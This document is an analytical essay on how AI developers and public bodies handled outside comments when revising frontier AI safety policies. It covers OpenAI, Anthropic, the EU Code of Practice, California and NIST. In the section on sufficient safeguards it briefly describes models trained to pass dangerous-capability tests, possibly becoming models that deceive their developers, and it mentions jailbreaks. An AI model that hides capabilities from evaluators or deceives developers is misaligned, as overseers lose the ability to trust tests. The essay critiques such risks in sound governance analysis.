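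OpenAI sounded keener on feedback from outsiders, which it called "instrumental" when it launched its beta in December 2023 (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*). It also provided an email address for comments, according to Akash (2024) in *OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*. But in the body of the beta, OpenAI set no deadline, asked no specific questions and did not promise to publish or answer the comments it received.

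At the time, OpenAI had a much more structured request open on another subject. It asked entrants to its *Preparedness Challenge* to imagine they were malicious actors with unrestricted access to its models, and to describe a catastrophic misuse that was unusual but still probable. The entry form had word limits, and the deadline was 31 December 2023. OpenAI offered up to ten top entrants $25,000 each in credits for using its models, and said it would publish novel ideas.

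This fits how Madry (2023), the head of the Preparedness team, discussed outside input in *Preparedness @ OpenAI*, a talk given nine days before the beta came out. Madry said the whole company had helped shape the rules on governance. When a listener asked about a simple way for outsiders to report in, Madry said the team planned to gather input from others because it would at least suggest what to look for. Madry seems to have wanted outsiders mainly to point out dangers the company had missed, and did not mention objections to its rules.

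Anthropic later made firmer promises to consult experts, but mostly about how it applied its policy. In Version 2.0, from October 2024, it said it would solicit outside feedback on its reports about whether a model had reached a threshold. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also has a section on external review of the company's risk reports. An expert who reviews such a report can assess how well the company has followed its policy, but isn't necessarily asked whether the policy itself is wrong.

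### Who commented, and where

The public comments on these first versions are mostly blog posts, forum threads and reports by nonprofits. The commenters include Zvi, who blogs about AI, and Akash, who posted on the forum LessWrong. SaferAI's *A Brief Assessment of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* is the most useful for tracing influence, because SaferAI submitted it to OpenAI as well as publishing it. Readers can only guess whether anyone on the drafting team saw the others.

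Zvi also described a thread by a biologist named Gunn, who thought that the beta's biological tests were nonsense and that OpenAI had apparently written them without consulting any scientist. Zvi found this a bit harsh, since OpenAI probably did not mean anyone to run the tests as written. In Version 2, OpenAI states that domain experts developed its biological evaluations. This answers Gunn's complaint, though it is unclear whether anyone at OpenAI had read it.

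Most of these commenters were already worried about catastrophic risks from AI. None were rival developers, government agencies or businesses that build products on OpenAI's models, though some of these may have written privately. In US rulemaking, by contrast, businesses often comment.

### Four comments on OpenAI's beta

#### Thresholds set too high

Stein-Perlman, who had expected to be happy with the finished version, withdrew most of his praise a day later. He feared that a system could plausibly kill everyone without reaching "critical" in any category. Zvi also thought the "critical" thresholds were too high, and proposed changing "all software projects" in the cybersecurity definition to "a majority of" or "a substantial percentage of" them. In Version 2, OpenAI changed the phrase to "many hardened real-world critical systems".

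This is the closest match between a public comment and the later text, though OpenAI did not explain the new wording. Zvi's comment may have prompted it, but anyone at OpenAI who tried to design a test for "all software projects" would have run into the same problem. Zvi had also asked OpenAI to add "many" before "hardened targets" in the next clause, but OpenAI left that clause unchanged.

Zvi objected that the top two levels for biological and chemical weapons were too close together. Zvi reasoned that if a model can help an expert create a novel threat, it can probably help a dedicated expert create a highly dangerous one. And if it can help someone who has taken an introductory course create a known threat, it can probably help almost anyone do so, because people can use AI to get through the course. Zvi therefore thought the two capabilities in each pair belonged at the same level.

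| What the model enables | Level in the beta | Level in Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| An expert creates a novel threat | High | None, unless highly dangerous |
| An expert creates a highly dangerous novel threat | Critical | Critical |
| Someone with basic training creates a known threat | High | High |
| Anyone creates a known threat | Critical | No separate entry |
| The model completes the whole process without human help | Critical | Critical |

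OpenAI kept one capability from each pair, which looks like a response to Zvi, but its new definitions could also explain the change. In its change log, OpenAI redefined "High" as a significant increase in existing kinds of risk and "Critical" as a qualitatively new kind. If its drafters started from those definitions, they would have put known threats under "High" and novel ones under "Critical" without Zvi's input. The change also dropped weaker novel threats, which someone worried about high thresholds would not have wanted.

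Akash was more concerned about autonomy. Under the beta, OpenAI could use a "high" model internally even if the model could do work that was a significant step toward improving itself. Akash asked the company either to lower the threshold or to describe how it would prevent an uncontrolled intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve themselves. The closest threshold in Version 2 is a model that helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a highly capable mid-career engineer as an assistant.

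Stein-Perlman's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* (2025) judges that this threshold is not too high. However, a model that reaches it triggers only security controls. Stein-Perlman tentatively wished that it also triggered safeguards against misalignment (a model acting against its developers' intentions) when OpenAI used the model internally. This is close to Akash's second request from 15 months earlier. Stein-Perlman still found the "Critical" cybersecurity threshold extremely high after the change Zvi had wanted.

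#### A veto for safety staff

The beta gave the Safety Advisory Group only an advisory role. Akash wanted the group's chair and the head of the Preparedness team to be able to veto the development or deployment of a model. Zvi went further and wanted risky decisions to require approval from the Preparedness team, the advisory group, the leadership and the board. He gave the example of the space shuttle Challenger, where engineers could advise against the launch but not stop it.

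OpenAI did not add a veto. In both versions it wrote that leadership could decide without the advisory group, which "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'". It gave no reason in either version. The repeated sentence shows that OpenAI meant the group to be advisory, but not whether it had considered and rejected the case for a veto.

There are reasonable arguments against a veto. A reader replied to Akash that giving a position a veto affects who gets the job. A company might then appoint someone less independent or less cautious, and a person who spots problems but has to persuade others may be better than one who has a veto but misses the problems. OpenAI could have briefly given this reason.

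In other ways OpenAI moved further from what these commenters wanted. Under the beta, leadership had to consult the board when appointing the group's members, and the board would receive documentation without having to ask for it. Version 2 drops both provisions and instead gives a board committee "visibility into processes" and the power to demand reports.

Zvi and SaferAI also wanted the advisory group to include outsiders. OpenAI did give a reason for keeping the group internal, but only in conversation, at the December talk before it published the beta. When a listener pointed out that a group consisting only of employees would have a selection bias, Madry replied that the group's role was to guide internal governance, that OpenAI had other ways to get outside input, and that he was aware of the danger of groupthink. In Version 2 the group still consists of OpenAI leaders, but it may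 ask independent experts for their opinion. This is consistent with Madry's answer, so the reason probably still held in 2025, but neither version states it.

#### What counts as a sufficient safeguard

Under the beta, OpenAI would test a model for dangerous abilities, add safeguards, and run the same tests again. If the score fell far enough, it could release the model. Three of the commenters pointed out that OpenAI could simply train a model against the tests until it stopped failing them. Akash asked OpenAI to rule this out and to give examples of sufficient safeguards. Zvi likewise worried that the company might do "gradient descent on our metrics".

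SaferAI explained the problem in most detail. Training late in a model's development tends to change its behavior without removing the underlying ability. A company that makes only the changes needed to pass the tests will therefore tend to select models that do badly on them but better elsewhere. In the worst case, it could select models that deceive their developers. SaferAI also pointed out that a model just below the threshold in every category might be more dangerous than one that exceeds a single threshold.

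OpenAI changed this part of the policy more than any other. Its change log said the company was moving beyond the "flawed approach of re-running capability evaluations on the safeguarded model". The policy now requires a report that lists the ways a severe harm could happen, matches each with safeguards, and assesses how well they work. An appendix gives examples, such as paying outsiders to find jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's refusals.

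This is the only one of the four comments where OpenAI conceded that the beta was wrong, so it is the most likely of the four to have influenced the new version. But OpenAI never explained the flaw. It may have meant the danger of training to the test, or the problem Stein-Perlman describes, that a model can refuse every question in an ordinary test and still be jailbroken. OpenAI could have learned about the jailbreak problem from its own releases. Stein-Perlman says that the new version fixes the problem, but that OpenAI still does not say how confident it must be that the safeguards work, so Akash's main question, what would be enough, remains largely unanswered.

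#### Protecting models from theft

In the beta, OpenAI promised to strengthen its security before a model reached "high" risk, and listed measures that this "might require". Zvi disliked the word "might". Akash wanted a section on protecting model weights, with commitments like Anthropic's to keep out particular kinds of attackers. SaferAI proposed exact security levels, under which only state-backed attackers should be able to steal a "medium" model and nobody, not even a state spending billions, should be able to steal a "high" one.

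Version 2 has a security appendix more than a page long, which lists practices that OpenAI writes it "will require", including strict limits on who can access models, continuous monitoring and regular outside audits. So OpenAI added the section Akash wanted and dropped the word Zvi disliked, but it did not say which attackers its security should stop. Stein-Perlman found it impossible to judge the company's security from such general principles.

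The change log does not mention the security appendix separately or explain why the appendix names no attackers. OpenAI may have thought that naming attackers would help them, or that it could not promise to keep out a state. Its security team might also have written the same appendix if nobody had commented, since much of it describes standard practices that OpenAI aligns with established security frameworks.

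### Features that commenters wanted to keep

Commenters also praised parts of the beta, some of which OpenAI later dropped. SaferAI and Zvi liked its plan to test models whenever effective compute doubled, since Anthropic waited for a fourfold increase. SaferAI cited evidence that one important ability had emerged over a fivefold increase, so less frequent testing might miss a dangerous change. Version 2 has no such interval. OpenAI's general point about needing faster tests may explain this, but its change log does not mention the doubling rule.

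OpenAI was more open about its decision on safety drills, in which staff would practice responding to an emergency. The beta called for at least one a year. SaferAI praised the idea, and Akash wanted drills more often, ideally once a month. OpenAI instead gave them lower priority, explaining that it was shifting its attention to continuous testing of its safeguards, "a more durable approach". This doesn't really address Akash's view that drills would give staff practice in handling emergencies, because a company can test its safeguards all year without finding out whether its leaders would make good decisions in an emergency.

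### Criticism of Anthropic's Version 1.0

In May 2024, Anthropic published reflections on its first months under the policy and announced that it was working on a new version. It acknowledged that parts of Version 1.0 were ambiguous and that very specific requirements were unlikely to last, and it set out five high-level commitments for the next version. This was probably the closest Anthropic came to consulting the public before a revision, because readers had five months to respond, although they had no draft wording to comment on.

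One criticism concerned the autonomy test, in which a model reached the threshold if it passed half of a set of tasks. *Responsible Scaling*, a report from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), objected that it was hard to tell how much risk to society this score represented. IAPS wanted thresholds stated as absolute risks, such as a 0.01 percentage-point chance of a biological catastrophe caused by AI.

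In May, Anthropic conceded that deciding in advance which test results would count might produce "somewhat crude or arbitrary thresholds", but defended the practice, arguing that clear commitments make it harder to relax standards under pressure to release a product. In October it nevertheless replaced the autonomy threshold with a "checkpoint". When a model reaches the checkpoint, Anthropic tests it further and speeds up work on stronger safeguards, but the higher safety standard no longer applies automatically.

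Anthropic abandoned the threshold that IAPS had criticized, but did not replace it with the kind of number IAPS wanted. A reader complained in October that the change was large and unexplained. The May reflections partly explain it, because they show that Anthropic already had doubts about such thresholds. But they don't explain why the argument about pressure no longer seemed strong enough, and they don't credit IAPS.

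Critics also objected to the name. Zvi considered "responsible scaling policy" inaccurate, and Akash disliked the assumption that companies could definitely scale responsibly. *Scaling AI Safely*, an article from the Federation of American Scientists, said OpenAI's "Preparedness Framework" communicated the idea more clearly. Anthropic has kept its name through every version up to 3.4. A provision that survives repeated criticism can reveal as much about a company's intentions as one that changes, provided the company explains why it kept it.

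#### Answers in a comment thread

Some of the best explanations of Anthropic's policy came from an employee who answered questions about the May post on a forum. Anthropic had estimated a 30% chance that, with three months of improvement in techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, the model would trigger the warning test for autonomy. A reader asked how high that estimate would have to be for Anthropic to treat the test as already triggered.

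The employee answered that the estimate should not trigger anything. The warning tests were already easier than the tests for real danger, which had their own safety buffer, so another buffer would be redundant. Tying a pause to the forecasts would also distort them, presumably because forecasters would know that a high number could stop the company's work.

This is a good record of intent because it gives reasons for a particular choice at the time. But it was one employee's explanation in a comment thread, and the employee admitted to having had different tests in mind from some colleagues when making the forecasts. A later reader can't tell whether Anthropic's leadership or board had the same reasons. The employee also didn't answer one of the more practical questions, whether the three-month testing interval applied while a model was still in training.

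### General thanks and specific footnotes

In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI said it was "deeply grateful" to the internal teams, external researchers and industry peers who had helped with Version 2, but it named none of them. Anthropic had thanked "many external groups" for feedback on its October 2024 revision. It added that it had shared its assessment methodology with the US and UK AI Safety Institutes and some independent experts, and that this did not mean they endorsed it.

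Two footnotes in Version 2 are more informative. In one, OpenAI writes that its criteria for deciding which capabilities to track were "informed in part by Meta's recent Frontier AI Framework". Those criteria require a capability's risk to be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. In the other footnote, OpenAI writes that its adoption of separate reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards "parallels Anthropic's updated RSP".

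These attributions are better evidence than the thanks because they connect a particular provision to a particular public document. Readers can compare the two texts, and Meta or Anthropic could object if the claim were wrong. Nobody could disprove, or learn much from, the claim that unnamed researchers contributed "invaluable insights". The footnote on Meta also helps to date the drafting. Meta's policy came out around February 2025, so OpenAI probably settled on its final criteria in the last few months before Version 2.

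The footnotes also don't establish exactly what OpenAI took from other companies. "In part" leaves open which of the five criteria came from Meta, and "parallels" could describe two companies arriving at the same idea independently. In its announcement, OpenAI described the capability reports as a new name for the scorecard it had already planned in the beta, so it may have taken less from Anthropic than the footnote suggests. The reports also differ in purpose, since Anthropic had to argue in its reports that a model was safely below a threshold, while OpenAI uses its reports to collect test results so that the advisory group can decide.

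Both footnotes credit other developers. OpenAI did not name Akash, Zvi or SaferAI in Version 2, though their comments were as public as Meta's policy. OpenAI may not have used the comments, or its drafters may have thought that only other companies' policies needed a citation.

### The case for informal feedback

Developers have some good reasons not to run a formal comment process. It would take time, and they may need to change a policy quickly when a new model surprises them. Experts may speak more freely in private, especially if they disagree with colleagues or with a government they work for. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* covers subjects such as biological weapons, where an expert's best objection might be that the company has overlooked an easier way to cause harm, and the company should not publish that objection.

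Publishing more also has practical drawbacks. On the forum in May 2024, readers asked Anthropic for details of its procedure for reporting violations of the policy. The employee replied that staff would have to spend time reviewing internal documents before release, and that someone might seize on a misreading of them. One reader who had asked mostly accepted this, and suggested letting an outside auditor read the documents and publish an opinion. Another thought the worst outcome would be that "a few people say mean things about it".

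These arguments justify keeping some comments private, but they are weak reasons for answering none of them. OpenAI had almost 16 months between the beta and Version 2, enough time to summarize the main objections in a page or two, leave out the names of people who wanted privacy, and answer each objection briefly. Answering the request for a veto, or explaining why safeguards against misalignment did not apply to models that speed up AI research, would have revealed nothing useful to an attacker. On security, OpenAI could have said that it had considered naming the attackers it aimed to stop and had decided against it.

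A summary would be less reliable than a docket, because the company would choose which objections to include. But since SaferAI, Akash and Zvi had published their comments, readers could at least have checked whether OpenAI had left theirs out.

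## Consultations on AI rules that published more of their record

OpenAI and Anthropic never publicly summarized or replied to the comments on their first safety policies. Other bodies that wrote rules for advanced AI in 2024 and 2025 published more about the comments they received, although none used notice-and-comment rulemaking. The European Union consulted on its Code of Practice, a group of academics consulted on a report for California's governor, and the US standards agency NIST consulted on guidelines against misuse. OpenAI also surveyed about 1,000 people on how its models should behave, and reported which of the resulting proposals it had rejected.

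### The EU Code of Practice

The European AI Office organized the drafting of the Code but left the writing to 13 independent experts. They chaired four working groups, on transparency and copyright, risk assessment, technical safeguards, and governance. The office invited people to apply in July 2024 and held the opening meeting on 30 September with nearly 1,000 participants, according to the European Commission's web page *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Unlike in US rulemaking, only participants and official observers could comment on the drafts.

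| Text | Published | Comments due | What the chairs added to help readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| First draft | November 2024 | 28 November 2024 | Open questions under the measures |
| Second draft | 19 December 2024 | 15 January 2025 | Explanations of changes |
| Third draft | 11 March 2025 | 30 March 2025 | Two FAQs and an explainer |
| Final text | 10 July 2025 | None | A general statement |

The AI Act called for a final text by 2 May 2025, so the Code was about ten weeks late. The final version came just over nine months after the opening meeting.

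An initial consultation drew 427 submissions, and a survey on the first draft drew 354. The European Commission used the survey form, *First Draft General Purpose AI Code of Practice Survey* (2024), to ask participants to rate the measures as well as comment on them. The Commission does not appear to have published the individual submissions, so outsiders have to rely on the chairs' account of them.

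#### Outside testing before release

In the European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), the chairs proposed that companies "ensure sufficient independent expert testing before deployment" of models with systemic risk. They did not define "sufficient", but beside the rule they printed questions about when outside assessment would be counterproductive or unnecessary, who counts as an appropriate evaluator, and how the Code should allow for the immaturity of the industry. A later reader can tell from these questions that the chairs knew the rule was incomplete.

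The chairs made the rule narrower and more precise in the European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. A company would need outside assessors for a particular risk in either of two situations:

- It could not provide enough evidence that its model added no risk beyond that of models already on the EU market.
- It lacked the expertise or information to assess the risk itself.

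A company that searched in good faith and found no qualified assessor could rely on its own assessment if it justified this in its report on the model. The chairs also listed the qualifications an assessor needed, including expertise, information security and independence from the company.

Below the rule, the chairs explained why they had changed it. Some commenters had wanted stricter requirements, and others had wanted outside assessment to be entirely voluntary. AI companies in particular objected that outside assessment was still a young field, that assessments might be unnecessary and onerous, and that the rule could turn into a system of official approval before release. The chairs answered the last objection by saying that a company would submit the results only when it deployed the model, and that it could disagree with the assessors' recommendations, so it "need not follow them".

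This explanation is a good record of intent because it gives the objection, which group raised it, what changed and why. It would be strong evidence against anyone who later argued that a negative assessment was supposed to block a release automatically. The chairs gave a less complete answer to the people who wanted mandatory testing. They said the new text clarified when outside assessment was appropriate, in line with their reading of the AI Act, but they did not explain why the case for testing every such model did not persuade them.

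They changed the rule again before July 2025. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) summarizes the final version. Companies must have their models assessed by qualified independent evaluators, unless a model is already proven comparably safe or they cannot secure evaluators after reasonable efforts. Both exceptions resemble parts of the second draft. But the summary includes nothing like the condition about a company's lack of expertise, which could have required outside help even for a model no riskier than existing ones.

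The December explanation doesn't cover changes the chairs made after December. In a statement on the final safety chapter, reproduced on the website EU Artificial Intelligence Act, they mention "difficult trade-offs" and "challenging legal constraints", but these phrases are too general to explain a particular clause. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) names all nine chairs and vice-chairs responsible for the chapter on its cover, so readers know whom to ask. OpenAI and Anthropic did not say who had drafted each part of their policies.

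The chairs also warned against inferring too much from unchanged text. In the second draft, they wrote that if they had left something unchanged, "we simply may not have addressed these aspects yet". The same could be true of clauses that companies kept despite criticism, such as the one denying OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group a veto.

#### Complaints about unequal access

AI companies could attend special workshops with the chairs as well as the meetings open to all participants. The Commission justified this by pointing out that the Code was mainly addressed to them. Two groups that campaign against corporate lobbying investigated the process in Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*, which drew on interviews with insiders and leaked lobby papers.

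They found that about 350 other organizations had no access to these workshops. Their sources said these organizations never received the minutes, despite a commitment to distribute them. In the larger meetings, participants submitted questions in advance and voted on them, and the AI Office normally considered the top ten. One participant could not get a list of the others, so she wrote down names she saw on the screen and looked them up later. Civil society groups got their own workshop only after the third draft. One participant said the organizers told them at that point that only minor changes were still possible.

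Google complained of the opposite problem, that other participants heavily outnumbered model developers. But the developers had another kind of influence, because the Code is voluntary and would have achieved little if they had refused to sign it. Meta's top lobbyist said the company would not sign without significant changes.

The investigators also found that Google and Microsoft had used identical wording to argue that large-scale illegal discrimination should not be on the list of risks every company must assess. The chairs moved this risk to an optional list in the third draft, though they may have had reasons other than the lobbying. Outsiders learned of the matching wording only because someone leaked the papers. If the Commission had published the submissions, anyone could have searched them for shared text.

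Outside consultants reviewed or summarized some of the written comments, according to the investigators' sources. Their firms had business ties to large AI developers. A professor of public management told the investigators that such ties are not automatically a conflict of interest. Kroet (2025) reported in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* that the campaigners planned to complain to the European Ombudsman. Whatever the merits of the complaint, a summary of comments is harder to trust when outsiders cannot compare it with the originals.

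*How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (Nemitz and Oueslati, 2025) argues that the Commission gave a few leading US companies privileged access near the end of the process as well. Chatham House's *The EU's new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) reports that some civil society groups praised how inclusive the drafting was, but said its speed and the technical knowledge it required were barriers. The short deadlines were probably harder on groups with one or two people following the Code than on companies with large policy teams.

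### The California report

In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom asked three experts from Stanford, Berkeley and the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace to prepare a report on governing advanced AI. They published a draft on 18 March 2025 and took comments until 8 April. The final version, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), followed on 17 June.

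Anyone could comment by filling in a form that required only an email address. The form had five broad questions, including one about what factors would affect California's path forward. More than 60 people and organizations responded. Academia, business and civil society each accounted for at least a quarter of the responses.

The working group promised on the form not to publish individual responses or attribute feedback to anyone. The final report therefore summarizes the comments without names, then lists the main changes to each section, but it names 24 experts who reviewed the draft. Some respondents published their own comments.

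The published record partly shows how the authors handled comments on computing thresholds, which would apply a law only to models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. All commenters on the subject acknowledged significant flaws in these thresholds, but some considered them useful and necessary while others wanted a firmer rejection. The authors moved toward the second group, saying they had strengthened their criticism of relying on training compute alone. They argued that compute is a poor guide to how people will use a model, that better algorithms can quickly make a fixed number obsolete, and that developers were shifting computing power from training models to running them. They still thought a threshold could work as an easily applied first filter.

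It is less clear whether the comments changed the minds of Bommasani and colleagues. They attribute their revisions to further review, feedback and the rapid pace of change in AI, without separating the three. They also write that they hold "different views on many of these critiques", but mostly don't explain why.

For example, the draft compared AI with industries such as tobacco and fossil fuels. Commenters objected that AI companies were more cooperative because they voluntarily published safety policies and test results. The list of changes includes a fuller discussion of incentives and of the relationship between state and federal regulation, but no reply to this objection. Readers also can't tell whether the objection came from AI companies, which would be a reason to treat it with some caution.

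### NIST's guidelines on misuse

The US AI Safety Institute, then the part of NIST responsible for advanced AI, wrote guidelines on how developers should prevent people from misusing powerful models, a subject close to that of the safety policies. It published the first draft, NIST AI 800-1, in July 2024 and a second in January 2025. Anyone could comment on the second draft until 15 March, according to NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025).

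The institute announced this second round in the Federal Register. In the notice, NIST said that the new draft included appendices on chemical and biological misuse and on cyber misuse, as well as changes based on earlier comments. *New NIST Guide Addresses Misuse Risks of Dual-Use AI Models* (Werner, 2024, since updated) reports that more than 70 experts had given feedback.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Comments on NIST AI 800-1* (2025) cites a docket number, NIST-2025-0001. It is unclear whether NIST posted all the comments in that docket. Several organizations also posted their comments on their own websites.

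Two commenters said the second draft reflected their earlier advice. The Center for AI Policy's *Comment on AISI's Second Draft* (2025) welcomed several changes "aligned with our earlier feedback", including more detail on timelines. The AI Alliance, whose members include companies that develop open models, wrote that NIST had adopted many of its recommendations. Both may be right, but other commenters could have asked for the same things. NIST stated only generally that it had made changes, which does not show who influenced which provision. In that respect, its record is only a little better than OpenAI's.

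The guidelines were still a draft in August 2025, more than a year after the first version came out. The comments may not have been the main reason for the delay. NIST had written the guidelines in response to an executive order by President Biden, and President Trump rescinded that order days after the second draft appeared.

### OpenAI's survey on model behavior

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how its models should behave. In February 2025, the company said in *Sharing the latest Model Spec* that it was running pilot studies with around 1,000 people to prepare for broader public input. That August, it published the results of a similarly sized survey in *Collective alignment* (OpenAI, 2025).

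The participants lived in 19 countries, and about a third were in the United States. They had to be able to read English but could explain their choices in their native language. OpenAI showed each person 5 to 20 requests that a user might make, with four possible answers to each. The participants ranked the answers, explained their rankings, and wrote and scored criteria for a good answer. OpenAI did not ask them to read the Model Spec.

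OpenAI then had an AI model rank the same answers according to the Model Spec. The model and the participants agreed about 80% of the time. They disagreed most about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. To turn the disagreements into proposals, OpenAI used an automated process and a researcher who read the responses. Its staff then reviewed the proposals and decided which to adopt.

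LLMBase's *OpenAI collective alignment model spec update* lists several of the decisions. OpenAI clarified its rules on political content for a broad audience, refused to allow political content tailored to particular groups, and postponed a change on erotica. It explained that participants had judged individual political answers without necessarily considering whether someone could use the model for large-scale targeted persuasion. It also acknowledged that they had judged erotica without weighing concerns such as children's safety or emotional reliance.

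The survey gave OpenAI a lot of control over what the public could say. The company chose the requests, and it never showed participants its final proposals to check whether it had understood their views. The 80% figure also depends on how one of OpenAI's models interpreted the Model Spec, which the company admits is open to different readings.

Still, OpenAI released the survey data and said which kinds of proposals it had rejected and why, so it evidently could have done the same for comments on its safety policy.

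A survey of the public would be a poor way to decide which virology questions a model may answer, because most people don't know which answers would help an attacker. It might work better for deciding how much risk a company should accept, because that depends partly on values.

### What these processes cost

Time is probably the most serious drawback for a developer, because models can change before a nine-month consultation ends. But most of those nine months went into negotiating a new text among hundreds of organizations. The chairs produced a second draft with explanations only three weeks after the comment deadline on the first, despite having 354 survey responses to consider, though they admitted that they had not had time to deal with everything. The California report took ten weeks after its deadline, with far fewer responses.

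Staffing is harder to compare. The EU had its 13 chairs and vice-chairs, the AI Office and a consortium of three consultancies. California's report has 23 authors, who also wrote the report. OpenAI lists four core contributors to its survey and thanks 29 other people, but doesn't say how much time any of them spent. A developer that received a few dozen comments on a safety policy would need far fewer people than the EU did.

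Consulting the public on dangerous capabilities also seems feasible, since NIST asked for comments on guidelines with appendices about biological and cyber misuse. That material was more general than the thresholds in a safety policy, so a company consulting on its policy might have to leave out some details of its tests or defenses.

Organized commenters can flood any open process, and publishing the comments helps outsiders notice them. OpenAI recruited its survey participants itself, which made it hard for a lobby group to flood the survey but also prevented people from raising subjects OpenAI had not chosen. A company that summarizes the comments on its own safety policy could let an outsider check the summary against the full set.

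### Practices a developer could copy

A developer could easily adopt the most useful practice from the EU Code, which is to put a short explanation under each materially changed clause, with the main objections on both sides. Before that, it could print open questions under the clauses it is unsure about, as the chairs did in their first draft. Commenters would then know where their input was most likely to matter, and later readers would know which parts the drafters had considered unsettled.

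California's form would suit a company that worries about discouraging frank advice if it were changed to let respondents choose whether the company may publish their comments and whether to attach their names. A blanket promise of anonymity protects people who need it, but it also hides the identity of companies and advocacy groups that would have been happy to sign.

OpenAI could report which proposals it rejected for a safety policy and why, as it did with its own survey. It would also help to list the proposals it had not yet considered. The EU chairs gave only a general warning that there were some, so readers of their second draft can't tell which unchanged clauses the chairs had discussed.

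A company that revises its policy as often as Anthropic did in 2026 could not reasonably run a three-week consultation every time. It could reserve consultations for complete rewrites, such as Version 3.0, and publish urgent changes before inviting comments on them. US agencies often leave comments on interim final rules unanswered. The company could avoid this by setting a date for its reply when it publishes the change.

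## Reading intent from the drafting history: two disputed provisions

In their first safety policies, Anthropic promised to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models, and OpenAI promised to track how persuasive its models were. Both companies later withdrew these promises. People still disagree about what Anthropic's promise meant. It is unclear whether OpenAI ever addressed its own concerns about persuasion.

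### Anthropic's commitment to pause

In Version 1.0, published in 2023, Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling" of its models, delay their release, or both, if it could not keep up with the required safety procedures. It narrowed this promise in Version 2.0. Version 3.0, effective 24 February 2026, no longer included a promise to pause that applied regardless of what other companies did. The dispute is over whether Anthropic meant the original promise to hold even if its rivals did not pause.

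#### The evidence from 2023

The sentence about pausing contains no exception for rivals. Version 1.0 discusses reckless competitors in a separate passage on how the policy might change. The drafters expected most changes to be incremental, but could imagine "a substantial loosening of these restrictions" in an extreme emergency. Their example was a rogue state scaling so recklessly that it would probably cause an imminent global catastrophe, when AI could help with the defense. A competitor releasing a slightly better model with weaker safeguards would be a far less serious threat. Even in an emergency, Anthropic would loosen its policy only in consultation with governments, and would make its case in public as far as possible.

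A footnote in Version 1.0 is better evidence, because it concerns ordinary rivals. Anthropic accepted that a model might later need weaker safeguards if, for example, defenses against biological attacks improved. But it refused to count other companies' language models as a reason to weaken safeguards, since that could start a "race to the bottom". Anthropic did not think a catastrophic risk from someone else's model made it acceptable for its own model to pose one.

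Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. The promise makes the most sense if the drafters thought they might have to pause while competitors kept improving their products, though an industry-wide pause would have cost money too.

ARC Evals was more flexible. On the page it published a week after Version 1.0, now on METR's website, it suggested that developers allow themselves to continue scaling in some scenarios if others rushed ahead. A developer would first have to believe that others' scaling posed unacceptably high risks, and it would have to exhaust other ways of preventing them, including intensive advocacy for regulation. It would then have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that it was invoking the clause and that its own scaling was no longer safe.

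Both sides can cite this page. Anthropic said it had designed its commitments in the spirit of ARC Evals' framework, so its drafters may have taken this flexibility for granted. Or they may have known about the idea and chosen a narrower exception. The second explanation fits the footnote better.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, described the policy to governments at the Bletchley summit in November 2023. According to *Dario Amodei's prepared remarks from the UK AI Safety Summit*, if a model showed certain dangerous capabilities, Anthropic would not deploy it or train more powerful ones until certain safeguards were in place. Amodei did not mention an exception for rivals. But he also left out the emergency exception, which the policy did include, so his silence about rivals proves little.

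The remarks are more useful on who wrote the policy. Amodei spent 10–20% of his time on it for three months, devised the system of AI Safety Levels and wrote several drafts from scratch. A co-founder spent half their time on it for three months. The drafts might show whether anyone proposed an exception for rivals, but Anthropic does not appear to have published them.

By Version 2, the policy did contain such an exception, which Zvi quotes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). If another developer passed a capability threshold without equivalent safeguards, or was about to, and this seriously endangered the world, Anthropic "might lower its Required Safeguards", reasoning that its own addition to the risk would then be small. It would also acknowledge the overall risk and invest significantly in making the case for regulation to the US government. This is close to what ARC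 Evals had suggested, and hard to reconcile with the 2023 footnote. It seems more likely that Anthropic changed its mind than that it was spelling out what it had always meant.

#### What Anthropic and its staff said in 2026

The 2026 statements are later testimony from people who already knew that the promise was gone, and many of them had a reason to prefer one reading of it.

In Version 3.0, Anthropic wrote that its previous policy had committed it to keeping its models' risks acceptable "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same". This account omits the clause on rivals in Version 2, but it describes Version 1.0 well. It is also more credible than most later testimony, because Anthropic could have avoided some criticism by claiming that the promise had always been conditional.

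Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, came closer to making that claim. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), a post giving his personal views, he wrote that Anthropic had always had language warning that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adhere to similar ones. That is true of Version 2, but Version 1.0 mentioned only the extreme emergency. Karnofsky conceded that it had been easy to get the impression that Anthropic had committed to pause unilaterally, and that Anthropic was responsible for this.

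Karnofsky also wrote that causing a substantial voluntary pause was "not a core goal" of these policies. The goals were to make companies work urgently on safeguards, try out practices that regulators could adopt, and build agreement about the risks. He held this view before 2026. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of the post quoted an earlier report in which he recommended "escape clauses" in case a developer without similar commitments came close to building more capable models.

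Karnofsky worked on the idea with METR in 2023, so his account is good evidence of what its early promoters hoped for. It is weaker evidence of what Anthropic meant by Version 1.0, because he began spending much of his time advising the company about a year after it adopted that version. A company can also promise to pause while hoping it never has to, and the threat of a pause probably motivates staff more if they believe it.

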